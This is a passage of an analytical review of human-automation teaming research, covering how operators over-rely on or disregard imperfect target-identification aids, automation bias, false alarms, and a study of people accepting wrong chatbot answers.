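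Later research varied the quality of the aid. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were 60, 85 and 96 per cent reliable, and the two better aids improved discrimination. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from the same university, reports that teams came closer to ideal performance as the aid got worse. This does not mean they used bad aids more skilfully. People who give an aid too little weight lose little when the aid is bad, because the best way to use a worthless aid is to ignore it.

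*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested 127 people and varied both the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. Participants fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance enough as the aid improved or as their own judgement became less dependable. Armed forces would have most reason to install an aid under these conditions, but the findings may not apply to information overload, because judging a difficult image differs from monitoring a screen with too many tracks.

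*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people judging faces with an aid, like those judging coloured dots, were closest to the least efficient strategies tested. It cites similar results from visual search, target detection and estimating numbers. Shared habits of judgement probably explain more of the shortfall than any one display does, but these are all laboratory tasks with separate, well-defined trials.

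### When an aid does more harm than good

An ideal operator would ignore an aid that gave no useful information, so the aid would do no harm. Real operators sometimes follow bad advice, so below some level of reliability they would do better without the aid. Wickens and Dixon, in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), pooled earlier experiments and put that level at about 70 per cent. Designers can use the figure as a warning, but it describes average behaviour in those experiments and does not follow from signal detection theory.

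The threshold should depend on how good the operator is without the aid. In the earlier example, the operator is right 69 per cent of the time and the aid is right 84 per cent of the time. If both give only a yes or a no and err independently, they disagree on about 37 per cent of tracks, and the aid is right in about 70 per cent of those disagreements. An operator who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would be right 77 per cent of the time overall, halfway between their own accuracy and the aid's.

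With that strategy, an aid does harm whenever it is less accurate than the operator. It would have to be more than 69 per cent accurate to help this operator, and more than 60 per cent accurate to help the overloaded one. An aid with an accuracy between those figures would therefore help only the overloaded operator.

Operators improve on the aid's accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right, and overrides chosen at random from the disagreements would be right only 30 per cent of the time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues more generally that users who cannot tell when the aid or their own judgement is likely to be wrong would do better to accept its advice routinely or ignore it routinely than to weigh it case by case. The paper presents this as a simple analysis, not a realistic model of how people use aids.

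Armed forces keep people involved in decisions to catch the aid's mistakes, but a reviewer who cannot tell when the aid is wrong will also overturn correct advice. Telling such a reviewer to be more sceptical may only lead them to reject more correct advice. Reviewers have a better basis for disagreeing with the aid when they have independent evidence or know the situations in which it tends to fail.

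A single reliability figure can also mislead when targets are rare. In the missile example, the aid was 99.9 per cent accurate, well above any of these thresholds, yet 82 per cent of its alerts were false. Positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are genuine) and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged objects that are harmless) are more useful to an operator. For the missile aid they were 18 per cent and 100 per cent.

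*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier experiments and found that operators were more likely to follow alerts without checking them as positive predictive value rose, and more likely to rely on the absence of an alert as negative predictive value rose. They checked other information more when the automation performed worse. Operators who receive mostly false alerts would therefore probably check more of them. This should protect friendly aircraft, but an overloaded crew may not have time to do it.

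In Schuler's own experiments, participants performed a tracking task while looking for threats in images. They accepted some loss of accuracy in spotting threats so that they could give more attention to the tracking. Counting only errors in threat detection would miss that benefit. An aid that doesn't make identification more accurate could still be useful to an air-defence crew if it frees someone to deal with another attack, but it would be hard to justify if it led the crew to shoot down more friendly aircraft.

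### Results across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers a much wider range of tasks. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The results differed sharply depending on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but still 0.74 better than people alone.

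Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation is underuse of the aid. People who give too much weight to their own judgement lose little accuracy when they are more accurate than the aid, but a lot when they are less accurate. In the earlier example, equal weighting reduced the team's accuracy by one percentage point under normal load and by more than three under overload, even though the operator's ability to spot the aid's mistakes did not change. The meta-analysis cannot separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

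Overload makes it more likely that an aid will be more accurate than the air-defence crew using it. If the average experimental results applied to these crews, aided crews would make fewer errors than unaided ones but more than the aid alone. This is uncertain because most of the experiments used general AI tasks rather than military ones, and the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any single system.

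Other results are closer to the laboratory findings. Tasks that required choosing among fixed options, such as identifying a track, showed a loss of 0.27 against the better performer. Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Displaying the AI's confidence or explaining its answers made no significant difference to team performance, much as the strength ratings did not help the participants judging coloured dots.

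The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found a larger average loss than the original, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.18 to 0.52 in the update and 0.07 to 0.39 in the original), and results in the update varied widely between experiments. It is therefore too early to conclude that newer AI systems have made the problem worse. Both analyses compare the team with the better of two measured scores, which is somewhat unfair to the team because chance errors in measurement tend to inflate the higher score.

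In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Most military decision aids also work this way. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that teams might do better if designers gave the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better than a person. Only three of the experiments divided the work this way in advance. Their average gain over the better performer was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so the idea remains largely untested.

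## Experiments on identifying targets with an aid

Sorting coloured dots is very different from deciding whether to fire at someone. Other experiments have asked people to tell friends from enemies with the help of an aid, mostly in the role of an infantry soldier. Unlike air-defence crews, infantry usually see their targets directly, but they can make the same two errors, and one of their aids works on the same principle as aircraft IFF.

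### What an "unknown" reply means

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army worked on identification aids for vehicle crews and individual soldiers. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes the soldiers' version. The shooter aims the rifle at someone and triggers a laser, which sends a coded query. If the target is a friendly soldier with a working transponder on his helmet, the transponder sends back a radio signal and the shooter gets "friend". If no valid signal comes back, the shooter gets "unknown".

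As with aircraft IFF, a "friend" reply is stronger evidence than no reply, although Bryant and Smith warn that an enemy might learn to fake one. An "unknown" result could be an enemy, a civilian, an allied soldier without the equipment, or a friend with a flat battery or broken antenna. The aid cannot positively identify an enemy, so it does not recommend shooting and leaves that decision to the soldier.

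How strongly "unknown" points to an enemy depends on who else is in the area. Suppose a soldier queries 10 enemies and 100 friends over the course of an operation, and sometimes 50 civilians as well:

| Friends with working transponders | Civilians queried | "Unknown" replies | Share of "unknown" replies that are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 11 | 91% |
| 90% | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| 60% | 0 | 50 | 20% |
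| 99% | 50 | 61 | 16% |

The soldier gets the same reply, "unknown", in every row, but firing at each "unknown" would be roughly right in the first row and disastrous in the last. Better transponders would hardly help in the last row, because civilians do not carry them. Kogler cites an estimate that the hardware is nearly 99 per cent reliable, but expects it to be less reliable in combat, where equipment gets damaged and allies may not have it.

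### Live fire in poor light

Kogler tested a simulated version of the aid on an outdoor range in Maryland in 2002. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at silhouettes that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. In each run, five silhouettes had standard American camouflage and counted as friends, while ten had a "tiger stripe" pattern and counted as enemies. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light. The darkest setting was close to dusk.

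Each soldier completed runs with no aid, with an aid that recognised every friend, and with an aid that recognised three friends out of five. Kogler told them beforehand which condition to expect. He calls the last aid 60 per cent reliable, but it always returned "unknown" for enemies, so 13 of its 15 replies in each run were the best the system could give.

The table shows how many friends the soldiers shot at, out of 60 in each condition. The fourth column is a calculation of what would have happened if they had fired at every "unknown" from the imperfect aid.

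| Light through goggles | No aid | Imperfect aid | Firing at every "unknown" | Perfect aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 24 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 24 | 0 |

Across all three light levels, the imperfect aid reduced the number of friends shot at from 83 to 38 out of 180. When each light level was tested separately, the reduction was statistically significant only in the darkest. The soldiers failed to engage about one enemy in ten with or without the aid, so they were not just becoming more reluctant to fire. In signal detection terms, the aid improved their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell friends from enemies.

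The soldiers with the imperfect aid also did better than they would have by obeying it, since firing at every "unknown" would have meant shooting at 72 friends. Theory predicts this result when a person and an aid have independent evidence. The soldiers could see the camouflage, and the simulated transponder failures were unrelated to how visible it was. Part of the difference may come from soldiers running out of time to shoot, which would have spared some friends by accident.

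Soldiers did not shoot less often at the friends the aid failed to recognise. No soldier shot at more than two friends in any run with the imperfect aid, as expected if they fired only at the two it labelled "unknown". On that assumption, they shot at 38 of 72 unrecognised friends, or 53 per cent. Without an aid, they shot at 46 per cent of all friends. With only 12 soldiers, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that an ally without a transponder gains nothing when the soldiers around him get the aid, and may be in slightly more danger.

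The timing fits this reading. A query took 1.9 seconds on average, yet the soldiers fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it. They must have saved time elsewhere, probably by examining the target less closely.

After each run, the soldiers rated how much they had relied on their eyesight and how much on the aid. They sensibly relied more on the aid as the light got worse, but they did not report relying significantly less on the imperfect aid than on the perfect one. There was some justification for this in near darkness, because ten of every 12 "unknown" replies from the imperfect aid still came from enemies. Relying this much on an imperfect aid would be much more dangerous in a street full of civilians.

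### A map that is ten seconds late

Bryant and Smith compared two aids in a modified computer game at Canada's defence research laboratory in Toronto. The 24 participants, who were staff, students and local recruits, guarded a checkpoint while figures came into view one at a time. They judged each figure by its uniform, weapon, walk and whether it was aiming a rifle. In one condition, a light on the participant's own rifle turned blue when they queried a friendly soldier. In another, they could call up a hand-held map with a blue dot for every friendly soldier. In the third, they had neither aid.

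Participants shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends with either aid than without one, and their d′ was higher. The two aids did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Most of these participants were not soldiers, and they fired with a computer mouse, but the aids reduced shots at friends as they had on the live range.

A second experiment, with another 24 people, tested the effect of an out-of-date map. The researchers delayed the friendly positions by ten seconds, first without telling participants and then with a warning. Participants still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but they fired at significantly more friends in both cases. Their response criterion had shifted towards shooting, and the warning made no measurable difference. Everyone completed the conditions in the same order, but performance recovered when the live map came back, so tiredness is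 an unlikely explanation.

A late map can probably mislead in the same way as a failed transponder. If a friend has been walking for ten seconds, the map shows his old position and nothing where he now stands. A participant who takes the missing dot as a sign of an enemy will shoot. Bryant and Smith write that maps of this kind typically lag by several minutes, far longer than the delay they tested. The second experiment had no unaided condition, so it cannot show whether a late map is worse than no map.

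People seem to respond differently when the unreliable cue is on the figure itself. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) used the same game with 30 participants, who had to tell friends from enemies by their uniform, rifle and movements. In eight of the ten rounds, two of the ten friends or two of the ten enemies had one feature normal for the other side, such as a friend in an enemy uniform.

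When some friends looked partly like enemies, participants required noticeably more evidence before firing, which was safer, and they did not shoot significantly more friends. With the late map, they had required less evidence. This may be because a friend in the wrong uniform is visible evidence that uniforms can mislead, whereas a missing dot looks the same whether the map is late or no friend is there. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

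### Advice before or after the decision

Some of the most cited evidence that people over-rely on identification aids comes from an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) reported in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*. In it, 91 students viewed 226 slides of the countryside around Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. About half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second, and then an aid displayed "present" or "absent". The students then gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. The aid was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew the figure beforehand.

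*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) gives error rates of 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers calculated these rates from the students' confidence ratings rather than by counting wrong answers. Each rate is roughly the chance that a student would be more confident of seeing a soldier in an empty slide than in one with a soldier in it, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers concluded that the students misused the aid more than they disused it, however reliable it was.

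The gap between the two figures is weak evidence of over-reliance, because anyone who sensibly gives an aid some weight will make more errors when it is wrong. For example, a student might have an error rate of 0.20 without an aid, midway between the two figures. If that student combined their own judgement ideally with the least reliable aid, and the two erred independently, their error rate would be about 0.36 when the aid was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. The gap in the students' actual results was narrower. They may therefore have given the aid too little weight, though this depends on how accurate they would have been alone.

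Participants' indifference to the aid's reliability is a more convincing sign of a problem. Someone whose aid is right 60 per cent of the time should rely on it much less than someone whose aid is right 90 per cent of the time, but the pattern of errors was similar across the groups. The researchers gave participants the reliability figure early on and thought regular feedback might have made a difference.

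In related studies with the same kind of slides, students saw the aid's answer only after committing to their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen slides, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81 per cent chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of participants in one study explained that they trusted themselves more than the aid.

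Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people who see the advice first are encouraged to adopt it instead of working out an answer, whereas people who answer first tend to reject it. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed. In one study, students made hundreds of separate judgements, each of which could combine their own view with the aid's. The other studies ended with a single choice between the two, where pride in one's own work may have had more influence. An operator with an overloaded screen will usually see the software's label before forming an opinion, so showing the advice first is closer to air defence.

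### Aids that do not need a transponder

In principle, automatic target detection avoids the "unknown" problem because the software searches an image for people and weapons instead of waiting for a reply. It can therefore mark an enemy directly, but it can also mistakenly mark a friend or a civilian as an enemy.

Researchers at Defence Research and Development Canada and the University of Toronto tested a simulated aid. Soldiers surrounded by screens aimed a modified rifle whose sight drew yellow boxes around some of the figures in the scene. The researchers varied the aid's reliability from 50 to 100 per cent and biased it towards detecting one type of target. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told the technology site Motherboard that detection was "much better" with the aid, whichever way it was biased. Participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in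 line with it.

His colleague Greg Jamieson concluded that such an aid need not be as good as a soldier to be useful. That is correct in theory if the aid's errors are independent of the soldier's and the soldier weighs its advice well. But finding a person and deciding whose side they are on are separate tasks. A box can help a soldier notice someone in the undergrowth even when the aid's guess about identity is worthless, and a soldier who notices more people also has more chances to shoot the wrong one. Hollands gave no numbers for either kind of error, so his account supports a benefit for detection but provides little evidence about fratricide.

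Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, focused on identifying targets. Thirty-six American soldiers wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a figure walk towards them down a street and had to judge from its camouflage whether it was friendly. The researchers made this harder by blending the friendly and enemy patterns, and by starting some figures 75 metres away instead of 50. The soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

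In all three conditions, a box surrounded the approaching figure. In two of them, a display above the box also showed an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

The researchers analysed data from 29 soldiers, after excluding those who were drowsy, unwell or performing very poorly, or whose data were incomplete. The average error rate was 27 per cent when the camouflage was unmixed and 48 per cent, close to the rate expected from guessing, when the two patterns were blended almost equally. The estimates made little difference to overall accuracy.

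The dots may have changed the kind of error, however. With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy" for distant figures in unmixed camouflage. Of their "enemy" answers, 18 per cent were wrong, compared with 38 per cent of their "friend" answers. With the dots, the rates were 33 and 37 per cent. The margins of uncertainty around 18 and 33 overlap, so the size of the change is unclear. Wrong "enemy" answers are the errors that can lead soldiers to kill friends, and an average error rate would not show whether they had become more common.

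Gardony and colleagues think the soldiers trusted the display more when they could not see the figure well. It is normally sensible to rely more on an aid when one's own evidence is poor, but in this experiment the estimate was also least accurate when the figure was far away. The soldiers typically answered within a few seconds. Distance degrades a camera's view for some of the same reasons it degrades a person's, so a real aid may have this weakness too.

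Gardony and colleagues also cite earlier findings that imperfect target recognition can cause attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on whatever the display marks and notice less of everything else. A soldier watching a boxed figure might miss a more dangerous one that the software had not marked. The researchers could have used the civilians in the windows to test this, but they did not report how well soldiers spotted them.

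Drone operators do work closer to that of an air-defence crew, because they work from a screen and software alerts them to possible targets. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) put 22 operators in the US Army's flight simulator with an aid that was either 90 or 70 per cent accurate. The operators had to check whether each alert matched a real target.

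The researchers studied operators' trust in the aid and use of it, not their errors. They expected operators to trust the more accurate version more. The difference in trust was smaller than they had planned for, and they judged that the design needed changes before anyone used it again. The difference was largest among the most tired operators, but with 22 people split between two versions and three levels of fatigue, each group averaged fewer than four, too few to conclude much about tired operators in general.

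### Workload, students and simulators

These experiments provide more evidence about unreliable aids than about overloaded people, because none of those in the table varied the number of tasks participants had or the number of objects they had to handle at once.

| Experiment | Participants | Aids compared | Other conditions varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogler | 12 soldiers | None, imperfect, perfect | Light |
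| Bryant and Smith, two aids | 24 staff, students and recruits | None, rifle query, map | None |
| Bryant and Smith, late map | 24 staff, students and recruits | Live map, ten-second delay | Warning about the delay |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | 91 students | 60%, 75% and 90% reliable | Visibility of the soldier |
| Gardony and colleagues | 29 soldiers analysed | Box, box with bar, box with dots | Distance, camouflage |
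| Wilson and colleagues | 22 drone operators | 70% and 90% accurate | None |

Kogler's dark goggles are the nearest substitute for overload in these experiments. Like overload, they made it harder for soldiers to judge for themselves, which made the imperfect aid more useful. It spared 11 of 60 friends in good light and 24 in the worst light. But the goggles did not reduce the time soldiers had to use the aid, as overload would. At 1.9 seconds per query, a soldier facing a dozen people would need about 23 seconds to check them all, by which time the first might have moved or opened fire. A map or an automatic detector covers everyone at once and might cope better with a crowd, but these experiments did not test that.

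Students are a reasonable substitute for soldiers on some questions. The live-fire and checkpoint experiments used very different people and equipment, but in both, an aid reduced shots at friends without reducing shots at enemies. Both also suggest that people can treat the absence of a "friend" signal as evidence of an enemy. These shared findings probably reflect how people use such aids in general.

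The error rates are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on how willing participants are to shoot, which the researchers partly controlled. In pilot studies for the Canadian experiments, participants worried so much about hitting friendly forces that they became overly cautious. Bryant and Smith therefore told later participants that the enemy was planning to attack an orphanage. Kogler gave his soldiers explicit rules of engagement after comments in a pilot test. Gardony and colleagues attribute their soldiers' caution about "enemy" answers to military training, which students would not have.

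Enemies were also unrealistically common, making up two-thirds of Kogler's targets and half of those in the checkpoint experiments. Participants who meet that many enemies have good reason to fire when in doubt, but an air-defence crew that did the same among thousands of friendly flights would shoot down mostly friends. However, a real crew has training, colleagues who may notice a mistake, and rules about when to hold fire.

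The simulated aids were also simpler than real ones. In Kogler's experiment, for instance, the aid's failures did not depend on how the target looked or where it stood. Gardony and colleagues note that current recognition software performs poorly in situations its training data did not cover, so its mistakes are likely to cluster around unfamiliar aircraft or an ally's new equipment. A crew could go months without seeing the aid fail and then see it fail repeatedly within an hour, which none of these participants experienced.

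## Why operators follow wrong advice and miss what the aid misses

An air-defence crew may see its aid work correctly for months before it fails, and long runs of correct advice make checking seem wasteful. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases, an operator who checks every case will find no error in 99 of them. Each check also takes attention away from other tracks, the radio and other tasks, so operators check less often or more hastily.

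Skipping a check usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right. But the operator also learns less about the aid's faults. If the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, an operator who checks one case in five will catch about one mistake in every 500 cases. Unless the operator learns of the other mistakes some other way, the aid will seem more reliable than it is. When it fails on a case that matters, the operator will probably not have checked that case.

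In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems. They argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Armed forces buy aids to help crews handle competing tasks, so the crews with most to gain from an aid may also be the least likely to notice its mistakes.

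The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Over-reliance also has causes other than competing tasks. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer in medical images.

### Events that nobody announced

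Skitka's students with an aid missed far more of the six unannounced events than those without one. Their steering was not significantly better, as it should have been if they had merely moved their attention from the gauges to the steering task. They also found the work as difficult as the unaided students did. Some of the attention they withdrew from the gauges seems to have been wasted.

The students estimated that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events and gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both. Yet 23 per cent of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Over-trust, at least in the sense of overestimating the aid's accuracy, therefore explains their errors poorly.

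A better predictor was whether students felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. This feeling correlated 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. However, Skitka asked about it after the task, so students may have described the work as the aid's job because they had left it to the aid. Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer commission errors. They may have checked more because they distrusted the aid, or distrusted it because their checks had turned up mistakes.

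Working with a partner did not significantly reduce either kind of error in Skitka's test of 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six events that the aid did not announce (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions (commission errors). Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. A briefing on the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

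If two people each independently missed 1.85 of six events, both would miss the same event only about 0.6 times in six. The pairs did no better than individuals, so their misses were evidently not independent. An operator and an aid that share the same data are not independent either. The co-pilots in this experiment also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the result applies more to a busy colleague than to someone whose only job is to check.

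Trained professionals make these errors as well. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75 per cent complied, while 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist made the same error. The automation can account for only the difference of 50 percentage points. In later work, the same group found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

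### Three routes to a commission error

An operator who acts on wrong advice may not have checked it, may have checked and noticed the conflict but sided with the aid, or may have looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) help to separate these explanations.

Their participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to find its cause and order the right repair, while also recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and responding to a signal. An aid proposed a diagnosis. To check it, students clicked on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. The computer recorded every click, so the researchers knew which readings each student had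 opened.

In the first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 had none. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told students that the aid was not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before acting. Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly.

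Only seven of those 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. This suggests that the 11 had not noticed the conflict, although they may have seen it and ignored it.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers addressed this by stopping the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings showed.

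| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Had not made every necessary check | 7 | 6 |
| Had checked but could not correctly report what they saw | 11, together with the row below | 4 |
| Had checked, knew of the conflict and sided with the aid | Not separated | 1 |

Three of the four students who had looked at the display without registering what it showed reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the display had shown a much lower one. This resembles the misperception that the medical team suggested in the Vincennes inquiry, but the students were not under the stress of combat. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake failed to recall everything they had checked.

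The shares are very rough because they are based on only 11 errors. The experiments are better evidence that the third route exists than of how common it is. This matters for any armed force that relies on logs to show that its operators checked a target, because a log can record that an operator opened the right window but not whether they understood its contents.

The results also do not clearly show that checking steadily declines. In the first experiment, students opened fewer and fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, but they kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the essential ones, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than like carelessness. Their checks were incomplete mainly on the hardest faults, where a proper check required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. In the second experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more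 likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen five. But those 20 diagnoses took about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years.

Seeing the aid fail made much more difference. Of the 44 students whose aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen an early error. Students who had seen the early error slowly regained trust as the aid kept working, but they checked more thoroughly throughout.

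Despite the commission errors, the aid in the first experiment reduced the total number of errors. Unaided students diagnosed about 91 per cent of ordinary faults correctly, so each would make about 1.7 errors over the 19 faults. Aided students made about 0.4 errors each, almost all on the one fault that the aid got wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped reducing errors only if more than about one in five of its diagnoses had been wrong.

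Of the aid's three versions, one gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the last also carried out the actions once the student agreed. The researchers expected more automation to bring more commission errors, but six, seven and five of the 14 students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis, which is no clear difference. They cite two other experiments, one with pilots facing ice on the aircraft and one on command-and-control decisions, in which wrong advice did more damage when it told people what to do. Groups of 14 are too small to settle the disagreement.

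### Choosing which cruise missile to redirect

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain looked for the same problem in a weapon the US Navy was still designing. The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, for instance when an enemy missile launcher reveals itself by switching on its transmitter. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to decide quickly which missiles had the fuel, warhead and position to attack it, and which could best be spared from its original target.

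No such operators existed yet, so the researchers trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and tested them on paper. Each student saw a grid of missiles and targets and circled the missile to redirect. In one of the two trials, the grid also had small circles whose shade, from white to black, showed how highly a computer rated each candidate. Half the students received intelligence in their briefing that the computer could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

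Students chose significantly faster with the recommendations, but not significantly more accurately. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, but whether it was right had no effect on how long they took. This resembles the life-support experiment, where the students who missed the conflict did not slow down either, although here the researchers could not see what anyone had looked at.

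The evidence for automation bias is weaker than it first appears. As in the experiment with the Fort Sill slides, more mistakes after wrong advice do not by themselves show over-reliance, because the problems with conflicting intelligence may have been harder. The relevant comparison is with unaided students given the same intelligence, which Cummings and Guerlain do not report separately. They write that their results do not establish cause and effect. Each student also made only one decision with the aid, so nobody had time to become complacent through long use.

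The speed gain is easier to interpret and could be valuable when a launcher may move within minutes. But the researchers were wary of trading accuracy for speed with a weapon. For the next prototype, they had the computer work out which missiles could reach the target, without ranking them, and left the choice to the operator.

### When false alarms teach people to ignore alerts

The opposite failure begins when an aid raises too many alerts. In the earlier missile example, the aid detected all nine missiles but also flagged 41 friendly aircraft. If the alerts came in random order, the chance that the first five were all false would be more than one in three. A crew that had investigated five false alarms in a row would understandably be slow to react to the sixth alert.

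An alert that is usually false can still be very informative. The odds that a given object was a missile were about one to 4,600 before any alert and about one to 4.6 after one, a thousandfold increase. A crew that dismissed the alerts because most were false would lose this information, which is disuse as defined earlier.

False alarms and misses affect different operator habits. An operator who has dealt with many false alarms has reason to respond to alerts more slowly or to look for other evidence first. An operator who knows the aid misses things has reason to keep watching the raw data even when there is no alert, which takes time from other work. The experiments that Schuler combined fit this pattern.

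Operators also find out about false alarms much more reliably than misses. Somebody has to deal with a false alarm, but a miss comes to light only if another source reveals the target or the target does some damage. If the aid in the example had missed one of the nine missiles, the absence of an alert would still have been correct for all but one of roughly 41,000 objects. Crews are therefore likely to learn quickly to distrust alerts, but may keep relying on the absence of an alert long after they should have stopped.

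This means that lowering an aid's criterion for raising an alert, though intended to improve safety, can lead crews to respond to fewer missiles. In an invented example, the change raises the share of missiles detected from 90 to 99 per cent, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of genuine alerts that crews act on in time from 95 to 80 per cent. Crews would then respond to 79 per cent of missiles, down from about 86.

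People may also overreact to a single mistake by an aid. In the life-support experiment, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one wrong diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided its advice even though it outperformed them. So the same person can go from relying on an aid too much to relying on it too little after one bad experience. In the life-support task, the loss of trust did no obvious harm because it led to better checking. It could do more harm to a crew that can't check an alert and can only accept or ignore it.

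### Wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania on how people treat wrong advice from generative AI. Participants attempted seven reasoning puzzles, each with an answer that comes to mind easily but is wrong. Some could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time.

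The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with the chatbot chose to consult it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 71.0 per cent on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5 per cent where it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8 per cent for people without it. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

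Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an answer without critically evaluating it. But the 79.8 per cent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Those who consulted it may also have been the ones who were stuck. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm.

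Correct answers raised accuracy by 25 points, so even a chatbot that was right half the time left people slightly better off on average. At these rates, people would break even with a chatbot that was right on just over a third of the puzzles. That threshold is low because the puzzles were designed to mislead people who worked alone. It would be much higher for a task that people already do well.

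In the second experiment, about half of the 485 people had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but it did not measurably increase how often people followed wrong advice. Those with the limit followed wrong answers on 72.3 per cent of the puzzles where they consulted the chatbot, compared with 74.6 per cent for those with unlimited time. The people with the limit also consulted it slightly less often.

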